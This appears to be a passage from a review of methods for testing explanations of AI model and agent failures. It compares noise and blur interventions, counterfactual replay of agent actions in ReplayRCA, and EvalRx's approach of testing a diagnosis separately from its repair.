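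Adding noise and blurring the background are not exact opposites, because noise removes detail from the object but blurring the background adds none. Blurring therefore can't help if the object was too small or unclear to begin with. A sharper photograph of the same scene would be a better test. The noise result shows only that poor visibility can cause errors, not that it caused the errors the model was already making.

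### Testing the diagnosis separately from the repair

A repair can also appear to work because the model would have succeeded on a second attempt without it. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, correct for this when they test repairs to office tasks that AI agents had failed. They return the task to an earlier point, replace one action and let the agent continue from there five times. They repeat this with the original action and subtract its success rate from the replacement's. The difference measures how much the replacement helped, but Canale and Soulis note that an effective repair need not identify the earliest cause of the failure.

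When a multimodal model decodes without randomness, repeating the original run always gives the same answer. The control therefore has to be a neutral change, such as an extra sentence that is as long as the correction but doesn't mention the image or the suspected error.

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *EvalRx*, test a diagnosis and its repair separately. Their system fixes in advance which cases an explanation covers, what effect it predicts and what result would refute it. It then tests the explanation, and looks for a repair only if the result supports it. It then compares the repaired model with the original on new cases and checks that the repair has not caused too much damage elsewhere. They report improvements in all 12 combinations of model family and input type, averaging 5.8 percentage points.

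The comparison on new cases is good evidence that a repair works. The evidence for the diagnosis can be weaker, because the system may test an explanation on the same cases that suggested it. Choosing the test in advance helps little if the pattern is already visible in those cases. The system also accepts some explanations on observational evidence, such as a link between a confidence measure and errors, but it records this separately from evidence from interventions.

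A successful repair does not make up for these weaknesses. To find out whether the diagnosis matters, researchers could also develop repairs from rejected explanations, with the same number of attempts, and test them on the same new cases. If those repairs worked equally well, the improvement would not be evidence that the accepted explanations were right.
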